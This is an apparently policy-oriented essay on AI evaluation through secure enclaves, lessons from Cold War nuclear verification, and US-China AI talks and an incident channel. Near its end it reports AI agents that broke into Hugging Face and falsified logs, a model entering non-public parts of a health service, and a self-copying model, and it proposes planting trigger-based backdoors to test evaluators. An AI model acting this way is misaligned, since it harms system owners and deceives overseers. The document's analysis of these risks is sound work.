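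### How much a score gives away

An enclave keeps a secret only if its output doesn't reveal the secret. Suppose it runs a 100-question test and returns only the number of correct answers. The score has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so one run can reveal at most log2(101), or about 6.7, bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten runs have 101^10 possible sequences of scores, so they can reveal at most about 67 bits.

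An honest test reveals less than 6.7 bits per run, because some scores are much more likely than others. But a dishonest evaluator could write test code that skips the questions, reads a few digits of the weights and returns them as the score. At 6.7 bits per run, copying a model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take about 2.4 billion runs. If the developer had left a 128-bit password in its code, however, the evaluator could extract it in 20 runs.

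The parties should therefore agree on a maximum number of runs before they start. Runs by evaluators who might pool their results should count toward the same maximum.

The limit also protects the evaluator. Singh and colleagues found that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. Identifying the best of 27 versions takes log2(27) bits, or less than 5. A developer that sees the scores can therefore distort a result with far less information than it would need to reconstruct the questions.

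More detailed results raise the bound quickly:

| What the enclave returns for 100 questions | Most that one run can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether the model passed overall | 1 bit |
| The number of correct answers | About 6.7 bits |
| Right or wrong for each question | 100 bits |
| Full answers of 500 tokens each | About 850,000 bits |

The last row assumes that the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 17 bits per token. AVERI's trial belongs in that row because its staff decrypted and graded the full answers. Google gave up little by allowing this, since its customers also receive full answers.

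The calculation applies only to the official output. If one party can also see how long a run took, to the nearest second over a range of 1,000 seconds, the timing could carry another 10 bits, more than the score itself. The parties can close this side channel by making every run take the same amount of time. Patterns in the traffic between chips are harder to hide, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues expect them to become a bigger problem in large clusters.

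If the host has tampered with the machine, it may be able to read the weights or questions directly, and the bound no longer holds. The bound also doesn't cover what the partners learn from reviewing each other's code. And it limits only the number of bits, regardless of their importance. A single bit could reveal to a rival government that a model can help design a biological weapon.

### What evaluators should publish

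Even if the enclave works, the evaluator has to decide what to tell everyone else. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should report why they ran the test, how they measured the results, which model and settings they used, the margins of error, and any conflict of interest. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 doesn't show that it is better. An evaluator can calculate this interval from the number of correct answers alone, so reporting it needs no extra output from the enclave.

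The institute would withhold datasets with dangerous content, insights that would help attackers, and part of any test set that might leak into training data. Instead of sharing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples.

What they withhold should also depend on the audience. They could send a working jailbreak securely to the model's developer or to the Network's members, and give the public a general description that doesn't reveal the method. But Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share only some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

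The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed a more cautious rule for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also has separate tiers for the public, trusted experts and private use, but it would release information more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't cause harm. That is sensible for tests about pathogens but would be excessive for a test of whether a chatbot insults people in Malay.

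Secrecy makes mistakes in tests harder to find, because outsiders can't check questions they can't read. The Network's exercises contained such mistakes, including a prompt about a copyright that had expired and a puzzle that gave the wrong file name. A developer may also know better ways to test its model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne quote Anthropic's comment, after an outside audit, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. One remedy is to let a second institute review the hidden questions in confidence, while the developer sees only a sample.

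### Why both sides need the code

Attestation shows which program an enclave has loaded, but not whether it is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out. If one partner wrote the program and hid a fault in it, the certificate would still be genuine. Both partners therefore need to read the source code, and opening it to outsiders gives more people a chance to notice faults the partners missed.

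The partners also have to confirm that the enclave is running the code they read. Each can build the program from source on its own computers. If the build process is reproducible, they get identical files, and the fingerprint should match the one in the certificate. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution.

Companies don't want to publish all the code that runs their models, so Trask and colleagues propose letting developers black out the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden lines call only approved open-source operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But the team judged it too much work to make Gemini's code fit this rule, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work on a commercial product like Gemini.

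Even the partners cannot inspect the chip's lowest layers of software. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target any one of them. That argument should reassure a British institute more than a Chinese one, which has to worry that the American government could influence the manufacturer.

### Which obstacles remain

Enclaves let allies test a model without the owner handing over its weights or the tester handing over its questions. They are better suited to tests with a fixed list of prompts than to tests of agents that need the internet, because the enclave has to block most outgoing messages. Legal work and code review now take more time than the computing.

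Testing is voluntary, so the developer also has to agree to it. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States that got access to assess its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Better enclaves might make a company more willing to invite a second foreign institute, but the company could still refuse.

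Hardware is a bigger obstacle between the United States and China. All the enclave trials described here used American companies' chips and data centres. A Chinese institute would have to believe that the US government could not obtain the signing keys. Moving the machine to Beijing would let a Chinese host tamper with it and run into American export controls on advanced chips.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the certificate it trusts. This makes the result more believable but increases the risk of a leak, because a single compromised enclave can expose the weights or the questions.

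Open models avoid this problem. An American institute can download Qwen and test it on its own computers without showing the questions to anyone in China. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with a closed American model. For closed models, cryptographic proofs look more promising than enclaves, because a Chinese institute could check a proof on a Chinese computer without trusting an American chip. However, the institute would have to let the developer read its test questions.

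## How nuclear rivals shared safety and verification research

In September 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, using a cable in a hole beside the bomb. Soviet officials had to wonder what else the cable might record, much as a Chinese institute today would wonder what else an American chip might record. By then the two governments had been exchanging some kinds of nuclear safety and verification research for about thirty years, but had refused to exchange others.

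### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock in the arming system of a nuclear weapon. A soldier or thief who has the weapon can't set it off without the code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, mainly because it kept many weapons at bases in Europe alongside allied troops.

The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech in Michigan that was partly intended for the Soviets. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks. It did not share its codes or warhead designs. Soviet engineers later built their own controls, though it is hard to say how much these owed to the information the Americans shared.

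Later requests went differently:

| Recipient | What the United States offered | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of a coded lock | Codes and warhead designs |
| China, 1990s | Nothing on locks, although China asked | The lock technology |
| Russia, 1990s | Joint work between weapons laboratories on keeping warheads safe and secure | Warhead designs |
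| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training and equipment for guarding weapons | The locks |

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compared such decisions in a 2024 study and attributed much of the difference to the technology itself. An American official could explain an early lock in a speech. It was a coded switch, and a competent engineer who knew it existed could work out how to make one. By the 1990s designers had buried the locks deep in the weapon's electronics so that a thief couldn't bypass them. Explaining such a lock properly would also reveal a good deal about the weapon, and the Clinton administration turned China down for roughly that reason.

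Complex devices also depend on know-how that engineers pass on by working side by side. This takes trust, which American and Russian weapons scientists had built through repeated visits by the mid-1990s.

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock for their nuclear weapons might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable them. Such a lock is an obvious place to hide a switch because it is designed to stop a bomb from working. Sharing a design for the recipient to build avoids this problem, but only if the design is simple enough to pass on.

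Complexity can't explain everything, because politics changed too. Russia in 1994 was a partner receiving American aid, while China was still under American arms sanctions imposed after 1989. The best evidence for Ding's argument is therefore the earliest case. US-Soviet relations were extremely poor in late 1962, but the United States shared the simple lock anyway.

### From the Conference of Experts to a worldwide network

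Seismic waves cross borders, so scientists could start working on ways to detect nuclear tests without either side opening its test site. In July 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. Their governments had asked them whether a nuclear test ban was technically feasible, but reserved the decision on whether to adopt one.

After seven weeks the scientists agreed on a monitoring network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions above about 5 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), with inspectors visiting the sites of doubtful signals.

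The agreement lasted a few months. The experts had relied on a single American test, Rainier in 1957, for their conclusions about underground explosions. In October 1958 the United States set off several more and found that the signals were weaker than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes would look like bombs. The new findings were sound, but diplomats had already begun negotiating on the basis of the earlier ones. When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected them of looking for a way out.

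Secrecy made another dispute impossible to settle. In March 1960 Soviet scientists fired 660 tons of ordinary explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan, and their delegation reported that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton bomb under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, an American physicist, rejected the claim because the Soviets "have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, consider the Soviet report understandable given what seismologists now know about the rock in the two countries. Few details of the blast came out until the 1990s. The Soviet Union had been more open about a 1,000-ton blast in 1957, quickly circulating technical details that negotiators in Geneva used.

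At Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, with members from both blocs and from neutral countries. The group kept to technical questions and ran three worldwide trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, stations mainly exchanged short summaries of each seismic signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Later they sent the full recordings. Participants could therefore start with data that revealed little and share more as they got used to the arrangement. The third trial's network became the starting point for the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

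### One magnitude, two yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each side now had to measure the size of the other's explosions. For much of the 1980s, American officials relied on a measurement that was probably wrong to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

A seismologist estimates the size of an explosion in two steps. She first measures the P wave, the pressure wave that reaches a station before the others, and converts the size of its swing into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. She averages this over many stations. Then she turns the magnitude into a yield, the energy released, with a formula fitted to past tests of known size:

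m = a + b log10(Y)

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The constants depend on the rock. Khalturin and colleagues quote a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the American site in Nevada. Suppose stations around the world record a magnitude of 6.1. If the bomb went off at Semipalatinsk, the exponent is (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, and the yield is about 158 kilotons. The same magnitude from a Nevada test gives an exponent of (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69 and a yield of about 491 kilotons.

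| Magnitude | Yield at Semipalatinsk | Yield in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5 kilotons | 22 kilotons |
| 5.7 | 46 kilotons | 158 kilotons |
| 6.1 | 158 kilotons | 491 kilotons |

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a seismic wave. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and carries seismic waves well.

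American analysts had built their formula mostly on American tests. By the published figures, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to 467 kilotons. The Americans had known about the problem since at least 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

They therefore subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but it was too small. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), an Air Force review panel in 1977 chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The government's constants were secret, but the published ones give an idea of the effect. At 150 kilotons the two sites differ by 0.40 units of magnitude, so removing only half of that difference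 would make a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 265 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

More stations outside the country couldn't have fixed this. Averaging reduces random error, which differs from station to station, but the rock under the test site affects the waves that reach every distant station. Combining different kinds of wave also reduces only random error, so the narrower range it gives can still be centred on the wrong yield. If one method is accurate to within a factor of 2, 95% of its estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Using three independent methods of that quality together narrows the factor to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5, which gives a range of 100 to 225 kilotons.

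To find the centre, the Americans needed an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield they knew from another source. One such test would give them a if they assumed a value for b, and two tests of different sizes would give them both constants.

The treaty provided for this exchange, but only after both countries had ratified it. US senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anybody could measure Soviet tests well enough, and the Soviet Union had not yet shared the data that would have improved the measurements. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the treaty's limit took effect.

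### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister agreed that each country would measure a nuclear test on the other's territory. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Americans brought a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. A bigger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so scientists can calculate the yield from that rate.

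This approach requires the host to let visitors learn what kind of rock surrounds the bomb and exactly where the bomb sits. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, described it as more intrusive than seismic methods. According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance to the cable shifts the yield estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. If the bomb sits at one end of its container, the apparent yield can change by a factor of three or four.

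The United States and the Soviet Union each gave the other access to a test site, a measured explosion and the yields of past tests. But the US government refused to publish the Soviet yields, even though the Soviet Union had said it could, so independent seismologists couldn't check their formulas against them.

The results were slightly embarrassing for the Americans. Their own cable method gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, over the legal limit, while the Soviets' distant seismic stations gave 140, the planned yield. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Distant seismic measurements therefore worked about as well as a cable next to the bomb when the type of rock was known. The Office of Technology Assessment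 had predicted this a few months before the experiment.

New verification rules followed, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of joint research between rivals that aided arms control.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX partly because it was useless for policing a complete test ban. Engineers have to dig a hole for it before the explosion, so it can't catch a secret test. A Pentagon official who had just left office said in 1988 that some colleagues hoped to hold off a complete ban by spending time on irrelevant monitoring methods. Soviet weapons scientists may have welcomed the diversion too, since they also wanted to keep testing. If this is right, the best-known example of joint verification research was also a way to postpone a complete ban,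 which many seismologists thought they could already verify.

Scientists without government posts had gained access to Soviet territory earlier. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American-run seismic stations near the Semipalatinsk site from 1986. In September 1987 the two countries' scientists set off three small chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to see how the rock carried seismic waves. The two 9-ton blasts registered magnitudes of about 3.1. The 20-ton blast burst out of the ground and registered only 2.7. A partner who knew the size of that charge but hadn't been there to see the blast break the surface would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the rock carried the waves.

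The American and Soviet governments could have had a seismic station much sooner. In 1979 the United States proposed putting one in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports, and American officials decided they could no longer supply the seismograph.

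### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors can't learn anything about weapons in storage by measuring nuclear tests. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead and not scrap, but the simplest way to do that would expose the warhead's design.

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A good detector records how many rays arrive at each energy. From this spectrum, an expert can identify the materials inside a warhead and their proportions, and can learn something about the layers around them. In July 1989 the Soviet Navy let American scientists measure a cruise missile warhead this way on a ship in the Black Sea, but no country would allow such measurements of every weapon in its arsenal.

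An information barrier hides the spectrum from the inspector. The detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed box. Before the inspection, both sides agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the container holds plutonium in which the ratio of the isotope plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which is typical of weapons material. The computer calculates the ratio, lights a green lamp for yes or a red one for no, and erases the data, so the inspector learns only the answer.

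The agreed limit has to stay fixed. If an inspector could change it between measurements, each answer could halve the range in which the true ratio might lie, and ten answers would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. For the same reason, the enclaves that keep AI models and test questions apart need a cap on repeated runs.

Britain and Norway began building and testing barriers of this kind together in 2007, under the UK–Norway Initiative. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it get any, so the barrier had to keep the Norwegians from learning anything about weapon design. For an exercise in 2009 the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the owners of a warhead and British experts playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt replaced the plutonium, so both sides could study the procedure without using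 anything secret.

Their hardest problem was trusting the box. The warhead's owner worries that it stores or transmits the spectrum, while the inspector worries that it lights the green lamp whatever is in the container. Whichever side supplies the box, or is the last to be alone with it, could have altered it. It helps to design the box together, keep it very simple and make several identical copies. The inspector can then pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to take apart. He can't take home the one he used, because it may still hold traces of the secret data, so he has to trust that the copies are identical.

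A green lamp confirms only that an object has the agreed properties, and a plain lump of suitable plutonium might have them too. The inspector could compare each container with a reference warhead, but would then need some way to know that the reference is real. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never used it in routine inspections. The British and Norwegian teams tested their barrier on stand-ins rather than warheads.

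### Whether the thaw came first

Much of this history fits the sceptical view that scientists get to work together once their governments have decided to get along. The experiment of 1988 came after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had held four summits and signed a treaty on missiles. The war in Afghanistan ended the Obninsk station.

Relations with China followed a similar course. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that American and Chinese nuclear cooperation came after the political opening of the early 1970s, and describes the Chinese as latecomers who were eager to learn (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). The two countries' weapons laboratories ran their own exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese spying. In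 2016 the two governments opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since halted official work there, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. NTI still brings together experts from both countries, most recently at the centre in July 2026.

Some of this cooperation, however, took place when relations were poor. The American hints about locks for nuclear weapons came at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. The Group of Scientific Experts ran its first worldwide trial in 1984, when the superpowers were barely talking about arms control. The American environmental group got its seismometers into Kazakhstan while the Reagan administration declined to join a Soviet pause in nuclear testing.

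In each of these exceptions, no government had to let a foreign official near a weapon, and each could stop at any time without losing much. Political permission seems to have mattered most for access to secret sites, and much less for sharing simple ideas or data a country was already collecting.

The early technical work also meant that when talks on a complete test ban began in 1994, diplomats could take over a network that seismologists had been testing for ten years. More data from the former Soviet Union then removed one of the remaining worries, that small nuclear tests would be lost among the many large blasts at mines and quarries. Khalturin and colleagues collected records from about 30 regions there and found that typical industrial blasts produce signals 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than well-contained explosions of the same size. Seismologists therefore detect about a hundred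 times fewer industrial blasts than the tonnage of explosives would suggest.

### How AI differs

Nuclear rivals worked together when they feared the same accident and could study a technical question without revealing secrets. It helped if their scientists already knew one another, and their leaders had to agree to the most sensitive work. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Of the conditions that helped nuclear rivals share research, a shared danger is the easiest to find in AI. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers by itself worries both Beijing and Washington, and the two governments seem to accept this, since they agreed in September 2026 on a channel for warnings about AI incidents. But some methods for controlling an AI model also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful.

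Ding's argument also changes when the technology is a program that can be copied. The United States could explain a simple lock and keep quiet about a complicated one, because nobody can build a complicated device from a short description. But a partner can receive a complete copy of a program, however complicated, and run it without understanding it. A researcher can therefore share a complicated AI safety tool without months of joint work, but can't easily share half of it or take it back. The American team took its cable home in 1988, whereas a partner that has received code or model weights keeps them even if relations sour.

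The technical question is harder to separate in AI because there is no unit of capability comparable to the kiloton. Americans and Soviets argued for years about the size of certain explosions, but they agreed on what they were trying to measure, and readings from a cable beside the bomb could settle the dispute. In the Network's 2025 exercise, the same model scored far higher on one collection of hacking puzzles than on the other, somewhat as the same explosion would give different seismic readings in the two kinds of rock. Seismologists can correct for the rock because both readings depend on a real yield, but nobody has defined the quantity of hacking ability that both scores are supposed to measure. Computing power can be measured by the number of operations used in training, so an agreement to limit it would be closer to the 150-kiloton rule, but two models trained with equal amounts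 of it can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

AI researchers have more contact across borders than weapons scientists had in 1958. American and Chinese researchers publish papers together every year, but most of these coauthors work at universities, and the secrets that matter are inside companies.

Private ownership of AI models also makes joint testing harder to arrange. Two governments could arrange the 1988 experiment themselves because they owned the bombs, the sites and the laboratories. If Washington and Beijing agreed to test each other's best models, they would still need the companies to cooperate. But when a company releases a model for anyone to download, foreign scientists get access without an agreement between governments.

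Such a model could be used for something like a calibration shot. Researchers in one country could train a flaw into it, such as a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain word appears, and send it to an institute in the other country without saying what the flaw is. Because the researchers would know what the flaw was, they could learn how well the institute's tests work, and neither side would have to show its most advanced system. The exercise could still mislead them if planted flaws are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

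## Talks between the United States and China

Chinese and Western AI scientists have so far given their governments mostly joint statements, whereas the seismologists had a tested monitoring network to offer. American and Chinese officials have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they haven't announced any joint research.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

An unofficial dialogue, also called a track II dialogue, is a meeting of experts from different countries who don't speak for their governments. The best known on this subject is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened its first meeting with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua. Retired officials have also taken part, including Mary Robinson, a former president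 of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

The participants meet for a few days, mostly in private, and draft a short joint statement. Those who accept it sign as individuals, so it does not bind their employers or governments. A professor can therefore agree to wording that her foreign ministry would reject.

At the first four meetings they asked for the following:

| Meeting | Main requests |
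|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic safety research in at least the same proportion |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
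| Venice, September 2024 | Governments and donors should fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify developers' claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and researchers should look for designs that are safe from the start |

No government appears to have adopted the one-third target. The British-led Alignment Project pays for some research of the kind the scientists wanted, but it has no Chinese partner.

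The Beijing list may have had more effect. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the latest safety framework from a Chinese standards committee covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The first two are close to items the scientists listed in 2024. This is weak evidence of influence, because the AI incidents of 2026 gave the committee its own reasons to worry about the same risks. The framework is also guidance, so companies can legally ignore it.

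Unofficial meetings can't replace official ones, particularly in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage fully.

### The official talks from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but no second round followed. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. In separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised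 the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions.

The clearest result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Peru. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting said, in nearly the same words, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, and neither side gave the other a way to check it.

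In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI, but their officials described the talks differently. A Chinese spokesman announced "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" that would serve human progress, while Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as TAG24 reported. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested improving the atmosphere by discussing disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings.

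Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate over tariffs, led the AI talks in September, and their teams held them during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

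The United States and China announced their dialogue under different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The ministry did not adopt the US term but said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported.

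The names could affect when officials use a channel. An American official might think a channel for "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might want to use it for an accident involving an ordinary model.

The governments also disagree about how the dialogue fits into global AI governance. Asked whether it would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Seven months earlier, the American government had voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

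### Whether the November round took place

The governments had promised another exchange by November 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there appears to be no published account of a separate meeting of the dialogue that month. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, said both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that they hadn't announced a date. Neither government seems to have published a decision from such a round.

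The presidents' meeting produced a broader promise than the one of 2024, but in a weaker form. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He first said this applied to "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would require a person to be involved when a drone picks a target, but the second probably would not.

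A written text could settle which version they meant, but the governments released none that mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

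Trump also announced "joint guardrails", which surprised people because he had long opposed regulating AI. He did not say what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The talks survived a dispute over chips. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced its limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi still received Trump warmly. Using trade negotiators for the AI talks may have helped, since they had other reasons to keep meeting, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could stop the talks.

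### What an incident channel needs

The White House announced the channel without giving a starting date or making clear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent didn't say in his speech on 10 November whether the channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

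#### Domestic reporting

A government can't warn another about an AI accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents.

China already requires some reporting, but its rules may miss the most worrying cases. Zhao explains that the country's binding rules for generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public. A Chinese company whose agent broke out during an internal test might have no duty under those rules to tell anyone. In the United States, a California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but federal officials would have to make the call to Beijing.

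Even an honest company may be late to find out what its AI agents have done. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

#### A threshold

The two sides also have to agree on what is serious enough to report, and American experts have different thresholds in mind. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gets unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

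The Australian case shows how much this matters. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a health statistics service in June 2026, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. If a similar thing happened in China, Triolo's test would require a warning and Chan's probably wouldn't:

| Incident | Test: unauthorised access | Test: serious harm |
|---|---|---|
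| An American agent enters closed parts of a Chinese government website and takes nothing | Report | Don't report |
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai | Report | Report |
| A model copies itself to another computer inside its developer's own laboratory | Don't report | Don't report |

A low threshold would produce many warnings about harmless events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the Chinese government would have to discover the website intrusion by itself and guess whether it was espionage. The lower threshold looks better for a channel meant mainly to prevent misunderstandings, at least when the intrusion is into a government system. Safety researchers would also want to hear about the self-copying model, but neither test covers it.

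#### Staff and follow-up

Someone has to receive and understand the warning, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators. CAISI would be the obvious American choice, though it belongs to the Commerce Department and Bessent runs the Treasury. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two presidents' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and act on what they learn.

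The two militaries are further along than the officials in the AI channel, who have to define their subject as well as their procedures. The militaries held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But their planned memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

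#### Sensitive details

If American officials warn China that an AI agent has accidentally got into a Chinese network and explain exactly how, they also reveal what the model can do. If they say only that an accident has happened, the Chinese have little reason to believe them, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing", discussing limited information about worrying incidents, including what is already public, before negotiating detailed disclosure rules. This would be easy to begin because officials could practise on an old case without revealing anything new. It wouldn't help much in the first hours of a real emergency, when the useful facts aren't public. For emergencies, the two sides could agree beforehand on a short form giving the time, the systems affected, whether the developer had stopped the agent, and whom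 to call. The technical evidence could follow once the developer had fixed the flaw.

### Shared terms and American doubts

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing institute affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. The dispute over "super intelligence" suggests the two countries need such terms. A Chinese official who received a warning about "loss of control", for instance, would need to know whether a model had failed to follow one instruction to stop or whether nobody could shut it down.

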